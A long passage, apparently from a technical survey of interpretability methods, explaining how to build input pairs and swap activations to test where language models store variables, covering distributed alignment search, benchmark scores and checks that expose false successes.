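Position in the text and value often change together, and the choice of source decides which of them a swap can reveal. The stories of Prakash and colleagues contain two characters, two containers and two drinks, and the experimenter can change each of these independently. In a simplified example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is "coffee". A site might hold the position of the answer (the second drink mentioned) or the drink itself. The predicted answers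 depend on the source:

| Source story | Source's own answer | Prediction if the position moves | Prediction if the drink moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, new drinks | tea | coffee | tea |
| Reversed order, same drinks | coffee | beer | coffee |
| Reversed order, new drinks | tea | beer | tea |

Moving the position has no visible effect if the source keeps the same order, and moving the drink has no visible effect if the source keeps the same drinks. Only the third source, which changes both, gives a different answer for each possibility, so Prakash and colleagues used it to distinguish position from drink. They also copied activations between identical tokens, such as the colon after "Answer" in both texts, so that the copied vector would not carry over a different word.

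Pairs of multiple-choice questions must also separate the position of the correct option from its letter. If both questions use the letters A to D and the source's third option is correct, the expected output is C whether the intervention transplants the position or the letter. If the source uses E, Z, F and L instead, the expected output is still C for the position but F for the letter.

Names and positions can be separated in a similar way. In "After Nick and John met, Nick offered a nail to", the giver is Nick, who is also the first person named, and the next word should be "John". Three edits of this sentence change different variables:

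- "After John and Nick met, Nick offered a nail to" keeps the giver's name but makes it the second name instead of the first.
- "After John and Nick met, John offered a nail to" changes the giver's name but keeps it in first place.
- "After Nick and John met, John offered a nail to" changes both the name and its place.

The third edit changes only one word of the original, but it is the worst of the three for finding out which variable a site holds. Mueller and colleagues include all three types of edit, so a swap that moves both variables together will fail on some of them.

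### Shortcuts that imitate tracking

A model can answer correctly by following a simple rule, such as repeating the last colour in the text, so filtering for correct answers does not exclude this possibility. A swap may then transfer the information that the rule uses instead of the state.

Steele and colleagues design their stories to defeat two such rules. The first is copying. If a story mentions only one colour, a model can repeat it without working out who believes what. The story about Carol mentions both blue and red, so choosing between them at random gives 50% accuracy. On their questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the story contained one colour, but 28% when it contained two.

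The second rule is to repeat the most recent colour. This rule is always right if the character whose action determines the answer always acts last. Steele and colleagues therefore randomise the order of the clauses independently of who saw what, and report accuracy separately for each order. On the Carol task, one 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% accuracy, but with a 28-percentage-point difference between the two orders, so much of its apparent skill depended on where the right colour appeared in the text.

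Researchers can randomise the order and still align the tokens by giving the base and the source the same order within each pair and varying that order from pair to pair. The exception is a pair designed to differ in position itself.

Worked examples at the start of a prompt can introduce another shortcut. Some models in this study needed such examples to answer questions about both belief and reality. If the examples used the same phrasing as the test, a model could learn to copy the colour that follows "believes". Steele and colleagues used different verbs and sentence patterns in the examples, and accuracy did not change.

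### Searching for pairs automatically

A computer can search for suitable pairs if it can generate many inputs and check whether each pair meets the conditions. Othello makes this easy because it has only 1,396 possible games of five moves, which form fewer than a million pairs. A short program can play all the games and keep every pair that has the same last move, boards that differ in one disc, and different legal moves for the next player.

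Chess positions are harder, because small changes can have consequences that no short rule captures. Leela takes the board itself as input, so Jenner and colleagues could edit the position directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that leads to it. (The original network also took in earlier positions. They retrained it to work without them, since inventing a suitable false history for every edited board would have been much more difficult.) Each puzzle served as the base, and they searched for a source as follows:

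1. Generate a few hundred candidates, each with one change: add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move one other piece to an empty square. Discard illegal positions.
2. Keep the candidates in which Leela gives the base's best move a probability below 10%.
3. Discard those that make the same move look much worse to a far smaller chess network, because they usually spoil it for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land.
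4. Discard those that clearly improve the player's position, since they often just create a better move, such as capturing a misplaced queen.
5. From what remains, choose the candidate that changes the small network's predictions least.

The small network has about 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. The search chooses changes that affect Leela but barely affect the small network, so it favours pairs that depend on calculations only the stronger network performs.

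This search limits how many pieces change, but changing one piece can change several facts about the position. Removing a pawn, for example, can open a line, expose a king and make a later capture possible. The experimenter also can't predict the exact output after a swap, and can only expect the original best move to become less likely. These pairs help locate important information, but testing whether a site holds one named variable also requires a causal model that gives the correct output for each value of that variable.

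### Minimal or random sources

A pair that differs in one variable has a weakness of its own. If the base b and the source s agree on everything except X, then replacing X in the base turns its state into the source's state, and

H(b; X ← X(s)) = H(s).

In a minimal pair, the predicted answer is always the source's own answer. In the Othello pair, adding e3 and g3 to game A's legal moves gives exactly game B's legal moves, so the test would also pass if the swap copied the finished list of moves instead of the colour of e5. A minimal pair also cannot show that a site holds only the colour of e5. The site might hold the whole board, and copying the other squares would have no visible effect because they are the same in both games.

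The solution is to add sources that differ from the base in a second, known way. Game C, f5 f6 c4 f4 g4, has the same length and last move as game A. It also has a white disc on e5, but its disc on c4 replaces the one on d3. White's legal moves are:

| Run | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Game A, the base | c2, c3, c5, f3, h3 |
| Game C, the source | c3, c5, d3, e3, f3, g3, h3 |
| Game A with the colour of e5 from game C | c2, c3, c5, e3, f3, g3, h3 |

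The last row matches neither game. If the swap transfers only the colour of e5, then e3 and g3 should appear and c2 should remain. If it transfers the whole board or the finished list of moves, c2 should disappear and d3 should appear, even though game A already has a disc on d3.

Random sources let many variables differ at once. They cover situations that the experimenter did not think of, and a swap scores worse on them if it carries over anything besides the variable under test. Mueller and colleagues drew half of the sources for their city-attributes task from random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. A swap that succeeds with these cannot depend on the wording of one prompt. But a failure is harder to interpret, because any of the other differences could have caused it, and for many random pairs the swap is not expected to change the output.

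For these reasons, some studies use both types. In the addition task of Mueller and colleagues, the non-random sources keep parts of the answer fixed to make unintended effects of the swap less likely. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, use pairs of tic-tac-toe boards that differ minimally but have different best moves. They then repeat the swap with an unrelated board as the source. If the unrelated board moved the answer towards the paired board's best move just as often, the contents of the paired board could not explain the effect.

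## Choosing which activations to swap

Researchers testing a hypothesis about boxes or beliefs must also find where in the network a variable sits. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so a 200-token story gives 16,000 combinations of layer and position, and the vector at each one can be divided into parts. Most studies therefore start by swapping whole vectors to find roughly where the information is, then narrow the swap to find which part of it later layers use.

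### Sweeping layers and positions

The coarsest search copies the whole residual vector at one layer and position from the source run into the base run, records the result, and repeats this for every other layer and position. Each pair of inputs needs only one source run because a single pass produces all the activations, but each combination of layer and position needs its own base run. The results form a grid of layers by positions.

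Swaps in two parts of this map have an effect however the model works. Suppose the base input puts the key in the chest and the source input puts it in the drawer, with no other difference. Swapping at the word "chest" before the first layer is the same as replacing that word with "drawer", and swapping at the last position after the last layer copies the source's finished prediction. The cells in between are more informative because they show at which layer the information leaves the word "chest", which positions it moves to, and at which layer it reaches the last position.

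If swaps at "chest" stop working after layer 40, the vector there may still contain the location at layer 60, but later layers no longer use it from that position. Swaps at neighbouring layers also replace much of the same information, because each layer only adds to the vector before it, so success at ten consecutive layers is closer to one finding than to ten.

A sweep can also separate variables that pass through the same token position at different depths. Prakash and colleagues used a base story in which Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and a source story with the order reversed and new drinks. They swapped the vector at the colon after "Answer" in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the base story's drink at the position of the source's answer. Swaps after layer 56 changed it to "tea", the source's own answer. So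 the colon first holds the answer's position in the story and later the answer itself, and the model looks up the drink somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

The choice of position matters just as much. *Slot Machines* (2026) uses prompts that describe several people in a row and ask which of them has a given trait. Swapping activations at a person's own tokens changed the answer, but swapping them at the next person's tokens had no effect, even though those activations also contain the necessary information about the previous person.

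A position where the swap cannot succeed is a useful control. In the price task, *Interpretability at Scale* also tested the token just before the first digit of the price. Activations at that token cannot depend on the price, so a good score there would point to a fault in the method.

### Several positions at once, and freezing

Sometimes no single position works because the information is in two places that have to agree. Some of Prakash and colleagues' stories state whether one character can see what the other does. In the base story the character cannot, so the answer is "unknown", and in the source story the character can. Swapping activations at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Swapping them at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Neither swap worked from layer 24 to 31, but swapping both groups together worked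 from layer 10 onwards. They suggest that the model keeps one copy of a reference in the sentence and another at the later tokens, and that attention connects the two only if they match, so replacing just one copy breaks the match.

However, adding positions makes the test easier to pass. If a swap at one layer covers every position where the two runs differ, all later layers compute exactly what they computed in the source run, so the model must give the source's answer. The smallest group of positions that works is therefore the best choice.

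A swap can also make two changes that cancel out. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks each character and container as first or second, and copies these marks to the drink and the question. Swapping the marks at the characters and containers changes both copies. The question's mark changes from "second" to "first", but so does the coffee's, so the answer is still "coffee".

The solution is to freeze the drink tokens. The experimenter records their activations in the base run and writes them back after the swap, so the swap can't affect them. Only the question's copy changes, and the model answers "beer". The swap worked between layers 20 and 34, but only with the freeze.

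Freezing the words between "key" and the last position can also block indirect routes, so that a change at "key" can reach the last position only directly. Path patching does the same for parts of the network by changing what one component sends to another while holding the other routes at their base values. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used it to trace a box task backwards from the answer. It first found attention heads that raise the score of the correct object, and then earlier heads that send them the object's position.

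*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also blocks routes by setting chosen attention scores to the most negative value available. The head's remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to one, which means the head takes more from the unblocked positions. Freezing a state does not directly cause this change.

### Attention heads and attention patterns

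At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones:

z = Σₛ αₛ vₛ.

Here vₛ is the value vector at position s, and αₛ is the weight it receives. The model computes these weights, called the attention pattern, by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. An experimenter can swap the whole output z, only the weights, or only the values.

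Take the earlier base, "Box 1 holds the key. Box 2 holds the coin. Box 2 holds the", and the source, "Box 1 holds the ring. Box 2 holds the cup. Box 1 holds the". Suppose a head at the last word gives 90% of its weight to the object in the box that the question asks about, and 10% to the other object:

| Swap | Weights from | Values from | Head's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | base | base | 0.1 key + 0.9 coin | coin |
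| Pattern | source | base | 0.9 key + 0.1 coin | key |
| Values | base | source | 0.1 ring + 0.9 cup | cup |
| Output | source | source | 0.9 ring + 0.1 cup | ring |

These answers match the causal model's predictions for swapping the box number, the contents of box 2, and the finished answer. A pattern is a list of weights over positions, so it cannot carry the word "ring". If a pattern swap produces "key", the model has read the base text's content at the position given by the source. The two texts must have aligned tokens, or the weights will apply to the wrong words.

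*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses the same contrast in looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The base starts at A and contains the rules A → B and C → E, so its answer is B. The source starts at C and contains the rule C → D. Swapping in the source's attention pattern should give E, because the head then reads the base's rule for C, while swapping in the head's output from the source should give D. The study concludes that attention patterns can redirect what a run retrieves without changing the stored values.

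In a box task with 300 pairs, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) copied the patterns of one group of attention heads at the final colon. This raised the logit of the object at the source's position in the base text by 6.79, which would multiply that object's odds against any other word by nearly 900 if the other logits stayed the same. A control pair kept the position and changed the objects, to check whether the pattern alone could transfer an object.

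A head's attention pattern depends on its query and keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* separates their effects by combining the query from the base input with the image keys from the source input. If this changes the answer, the relevant difference is in the image keys, not the query.

### When a whole vector moves too much

Swapping a whole vector requires no training, so it cannot overfit. It is enough to find the layers where information matters, and to test a variable when nothing else that affects the answer differs at the site. At the colon in the drinks story, Prakash and colleagues got the expected answers at the same layers whether they copied the whole vector or only a learned part of it.

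Copying the whole activation vector moves too much when the vector holds several relevant variables that differ between the runs, such as a city's country, continent and language. To move just the country, the experimenter has to copy only part of the vector.

A subspace swap does this. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The new vector is

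h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Multiplying by QQᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the columns of Q and removes the rest. Suppose the vectors have three numbers and Q has one column:

- h_base = (1, 2, 5) and h_source = (8, 3, −1), so the difference is (7, 1, −6).
- Q is the column (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- Qᵀ times the difference is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−6) = 5.
- Multiplying Q by 5 gives (3, 4, 0), so h′ = (4, 6, 5).

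The base vector has a component of 2.2 along Q, and the new vector has 7.2, the same as the source. The part of the base at right angles to Q is unchanged. The second number is now 6, although it was 2 in the base and 3 in the source, so swapping individual numbers could not have produced this vector. Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second column of Q would also copy the source's third number and give (4, 6, −1). With three columns, the swap would copy the whole source vector.

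The choice of direction can determine whether a correct hypothesis passes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a two-unit network that outputs "true" when both inputs are true. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them across the two units, then outputs "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. The units hold −0.34 and 0.94 for inputs (false, true), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (true, true). Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If that unit held the first input, the output would have become "true".

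Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead transfers only the first input's value. The units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". The swap also works with (true, false) as the source, whereas copying the whole vector from that source would reproduce its answer, "false".

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can read the right direction off a large model, so DAS learns it from examples. The experimenter chooses a variable X, a site and a number of dimensions k, and starts with a random Q. Training then repeats these steps:

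1. Draw a base b and a source s, and use the causal model to compute the predicted answer y = H(b; X ← X(s)).
2. Run the network on both inputs, swap the subspace given by Q, and let the base run finish.
3. Compute the loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network now gives to the predicted answer.
4. Adjust Q to reduce the loss, keeping its columns orthonormal.

The network's weights and the causal model stay frozen. Training changes only Q, which determines which part of the vector is swapped. The experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs.

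Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small trained network that compares two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis had one variable for each pair. In the first layer, which has 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA on the training pairs of 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60% on the same training pairs. In the third layer, DAS stayed at chance (50%) regardless of the number of dimensions.

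Swapping too few dimensions may transfer only part of the variable, while swapping too many may also transfer other variables. A variable with two values may need only one dimension. *Bucketing the Good Apples* used one, and trained DAS separately for every candidate layer and position. The contents of a box that could hold any of 100 objects may need many more dimensions.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace contains. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, with an IIA of 100%. But they then found a smaller part of it that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 98%, so the subspace was storing the two words themselves. The same test scored 51% on the network that compares pairs, so that network's subspace did hold whether the objects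 matched rather than which objects they were.

DAS can also find a direction that produces the right answer through an unusual mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a learned direction can make a later head attend more to the site even where copying the whole vector would leave its attention unchanged. Freezing the attention weights shows how much of the effect depends on this change in attention.

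### Learning the number of dimensions

With a vector of 1,024 numbers, a full search over k would mean training DAS 1,024 times. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* introduced, learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. It rotates the whole vector and assigns each variable a block of the rotated coordinates, with adjustable boundaries l and r. Coordinate i moves towards the source by a fraction

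mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) × σ((r − i)/β),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With l = 0, r = 10 and β = 2, coordinate 8 takes 72% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 27%. Because these fractions change gradually, training can shift the boundaries. It also lowers β step by step, and at β = 0.1 the fractions are practically 100% and 0%. For the final test, every fraction becomes exactly 0 or 1.

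In Alpaca, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the rotation alone has 16.8 million parameters. The hypotheses that the model checks the price against the lower limit or against both limits each reached an IIA of at least 85%, the model's accuracy on the task. Two rival hypotheses, based on the midpoint of the bracket and on the bracket as a whole, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for random rotations.

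The number of dimensions Boundless DAS selects is not evidence that it has found the variable. In Dalton's search for a carry, it selected more than half of the vector in two versions of a model (2,137 and 2,102 dimensions). But on new pairs, swaps in the first version almost never produced the exact predicted answer, and swaps in the second did so only 12.5% of the time.

### Choosing from fixed directions

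Instead of inventing directions, a method can choose from a fixed set. It gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, trains the weights so that the swap produces the predicted answers, and rounds them to 0 or 1. This is desiderata-based masking, or desiderata-based component masking when it selects components such as singular vectors. If the columns of U are the fixed directions and M is a diagonal matrix of the zeros and ones, the swap is

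h′ = h_base + UMUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The simplest directions are the individual numbers in the vector, often called neurons. Another option is principal components, the directions along which activations vary most across a set of inputs. A singular value decomposition of those activations gives similar directions, and Prakash and colleagues used masks over singular vectors. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a mask has 4,096 weights to learn, while DAS with 32 dimensions has 131,072 numbers in Q. The mask has less freedom to fit the training pairs, but it can miss a variable whose direction doesn't align with the fixed directions.

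Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a much larger set of features to choose from. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, ideally ones that people can interpret. To perform a swap, researchers set the chosen features to their source values and convert the change back into the model's activation space. Because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, adding only this change to the base vector is safer than replacing the vector with a reconstruction.

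### Scores on the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on the same models and pairs. The table gives IIA in Llama-3.1 8B as an average across layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables come from simple multiple-choice questions about colours.

| What the swap copies | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
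| Whole vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |
| Masked neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| DAS subspace | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |

As a baseline, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, swapped random subspaces on three of these tasks. These swaps averaged 16% for the letter, 33% for the position and 26% for the carry.

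Swapping the whole vector at the right layer is enough to transplant the answer letter. It does much worse on the position and the continent, because the same vector also carries other variables. DAS improves the best score by more than 20 percentage points on both.

DAS has an advantage here because it is the only one of the five methods that uses the causal model's predictions to shape the directions themselves. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better overall than plain neurons. Principal components did badly on the colour questions, perhaps because about 100 training examples were too few to estimate them well.

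In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad and colleagues (2025) report higher scores from two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. In Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the average for continents from 75% to 84% and for countries from 58% to 70%. It did not help with the carry, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so these gains need further checks.

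### Methods from 2026

DAS is slow when nobody knows which layer to search. PLOT, a method from Chang and colleagues, first measures how swapping each variable in the causal model changes the output on a set of pairs, and how swapping the activations at each site in the network changes the output on the same pairs. It then compares these effects. For example, if swapping the contents of box 2 should change the answer only on the first and fourth pairs, a site is a good match if swapping its activations changes the same two answers in the same way.

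PLOT matches all variables and sites together using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for linking a variable to a site is the squared distance between their recorded effects. PLOT can spread a variable's weight over several sites and give irrelevant sites almost none. It can also match whole layers first, then repeat the process within the best ones. It uses separate pairs to choose how many sites to swap and how strongly to swap them.

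Chang and colleagues tested this on the colour questions in Gemma-2 2B, averaging over the answer's letter and position:

| Method | IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, with principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Mask over principal components | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

PLOT makes DAS about 20 times faster but slightly less accurate. The case for using PLOT on its own is weaker, since a mask over principal components scored about the same in less than a quarter of the time.

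Muratore and Mathis address a different problem, the need to write an executable causal model and build matching pairs. They point out that IIA uses only the causal model's predicted answer, so their method instead requires a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, with C correct, and the source labels its options K, B, Q and D, with D correct. Swapping the position of the correct option should change the answer from C to A, the base's fourth label. The training target is the network's own probabilities for the source's four options, transferred by position to the base's labels. No one has to supply the correct answers, and the pairs can be random.

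This method and DAS performed about equally well on the benchmark when given the same data and amount of training. At one site in Gemma-2, training on random pairs from all 383 usable prompts reached 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for prepared pairs with correct answers. The method did worse than DAS on the city attributes, where the network spreads its probability over many answers. It also saves little work on the carry, because listing the possible answers already requires solving the sum.

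Training a subspace on the network's own answers matters most when those answers are wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions and tested them on 111 pairs where Gemma-2 answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping the subspace trained on Gemma-2's own answers reproduced its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers, so the first subspace better captures what the network computed. They also trained a steering version, which sets a requested answer without a source run, and it succeeded on 94.8% of new requests about the position.

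A learned subspace may be only one of the places where the network stores a variable. Muratore and Mathis took subspaces trained on questions with letter labels and tested them on questions with digit labels. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the swap moved the answer to the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the source had letters and the base had digits, it succeeded in only 45% to 49%, although the network answered 95% of the questions with digits correctly. The subspace holds the answer's position for both kinds of question, but with digits the network also relies on something outside the subspace.

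## Checks that expose a false success

A swap can produce the predicted answer on every pair without moving the state variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the same whether the swap moved the contents of a box, moved a word, or used a learned subspace that produced the right answer in some other way, so further experiments are needed to distinguish these cases.

### The swap carried a word

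Suppose the key is in the chest in the base story and in the drawer in the source story. Swapping the activation at the word "chest" in layer 10 changes the answer to "drawer". The activation at that word still encodes the word itself, so the swap may only have had the same effect as replacing "chest" with "drawer" in the text.

One check is to repeat the swap at the embedding layer, which gives each token its starting vector. No context has reached that vector yet, so it can hold only the token's identity and, in some models, its position. If the swap works just as well there, the result at layer 10 is no evidence that the model has recorded where the key is. Swapping at a token that both stories share, such as "key" in the last sentence, avoids the problem because its starting vector is the same in both runs.

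Late in the network, the copied vector may contain the finished answer instead of the variable. A source input exposes this if its own answer differs from the one the swap is predicted to produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses such a pair. GPT-2 completes the base input, "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", with "Mary". The source only reverses the names in the first sentence, so its answer is also "Mary", but the repeated name, John, now comes first instead of second. If GPT-2 uses this position to decide which name to avoid, transplanting it should make the base run avoid "Mary" and answer "John". Copying the source's answer could not produce "John", because "John" is the wrong answer to both inputs.

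Training can build the same mistake into a learned subspace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, consider a direction whose training target is always the source's answer. This training tests a causal model with one rule, "return the source's answer". Any network that can give the answer fits that rule, so even a perfect score is no evidence of how the network found it.

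### The swap opened an unused pathway

Intervening on a learned subspace can also change the answer through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to calculate by hand. Given a number x, the network sets its three hidden units to x, 0 and x, then outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could change the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

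With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, different swaps give these results:

| What the swap copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last row is a subspace swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0):

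1. The source vector minus the base vector is (4, 0, 4).
2. The component of this difference along the direction is 0.71 × 4, or about 2.83.
3. Adding 2.83 times the direction to the base vector raises the first two units by 2 each, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The first unit differs between the inputs, and the swap converts part of that difference into a change in the second unit, which otherwise has the same value for every input. The output matches the source perfectly, although the unit that normally carries x still holds 1. Copying the first two units in full has no effect, while copying only a part of them does, and this mismatch is the warning sign.

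Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to choose a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but, according to an earlier analysis, contributes little to this task. It has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in those hidden units that shifts the answer. The table compares it with a direction DAS found in the residual stream just after layer 8. A fall of 100% in the log odds would leave the two names equally likely on average.

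| What the swap copies | Fall in log odds of the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

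Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in its hidden units with an even stronger effect, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

A direction that falsely passes the test can probably be found in almost any MLP that lies between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The MLP takes its input from the residual stream, so its hidden units vary with the variable. Some combination of those units can also write along the direction that later heads read. Adding that combination to the direction in which the units vary gives a direction that passes the test.

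Wu and colleagues accept the phenomenon but reject the word "illusion". In their view, the small network computes x − x + x. The sum and the difference of its first two units each hold a copy of x, and the copies normally cancel. The swap changes one copy, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. They consider this a real discovery about how the network represents x.

They also object that the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction would reject a right answer. Applied to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries x, the test leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the 1.8 results from leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, it gives 5, and so does the remainder of the misleading mixture. The small network's output depends on a single direction, so every remainder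 points the same way and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so remainders can point in different directions and the test can separate them.

Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. In their own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and a swap that flips 4% of answers has failed by the usual standard. The log-odds measure can also make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log odds fall by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three swaps that each removed half of the original log odds would together reverse it.

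Both sides accept the measurements but disagree about whether two signals that always cancel count as part of the network's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that many MLPs would contain strong signals that cancel exactly, and the result with random weights supports them. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it. Comparing the subspace swap with a swap of the whole vector at the same site also takes little compute. The subspace swap may work somewhat better, as in the table, but if swapping the whole vector has no effect, a successful subspace swap is poor evidence that the model uses the variable there.

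### The map was flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate the activation vector before swapping some of the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without it. A reversible function φ maps activations to a new set of numbers. The experimenter swaps some of these numbers, then applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an activation.

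They prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. The proof covers interventions that use values produced by real inputs. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
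- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These are not demanding. In a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic, for instance, different inputs almost always give different activations.

An unrestricted φ can work like a codebook. If every story has its own activation, φ can map each activation to a two-part code, such as the contents of box 2 and a label for the rest of the story. Putting "cup" into the code of a story where box 2 holds a coin creates a code that no story produces. φ can therefore map this code back to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output "cup". The swap then succeeds because φ supplies the right answer, regardless of how the network processes boxes.

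Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a function, which the existence proof does not show. They trained reversible neural networks as φ and tested them on new pairs of inputs. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations lost much of their accuracy in the third layer, while the flexible maps stayed close to perfect in every layer. Before the network was trained, when it could not do the task, the most complex map already reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer. Random guessing between the two possible outputs would score about 50%.

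They repeated the test with Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. With flexible maps, the hypothesised algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. The largest model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA from the beginning. Rotations came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Running the same procedure on an untrained network therefore exposes an overly flexible map, which testing on new pairs does not.

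In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object performs almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for networks, because even a contrived map gives someone who knows it real control over the output. But they think an explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the price question with Turkish lira instead of dollars.

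Geiger and colleagues add that the maps were strikingly hard to learn in practice. This is true of one algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tried, which stores the first object itself and stayed at about 50%, but not of the cases above.

Most experimenters allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis do so because success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence. Steele and colleagues also look for results they did not train for, such as a subspace trained on one kind of question that also works on another. Sutter and colleagues would answer that linearity is itself an assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Small recurrent networks do store some variables non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps are a sensible default for now.

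### The subspace fitted only its training pairs

A full rotation of a vector of 4,096 numbers has millions of adjustable parameters, while a typical experiment has about a thousand training pairs. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training sentences contain only a few names. In their experiment on facts, they trained a direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably fail on every other pair of landmarks.

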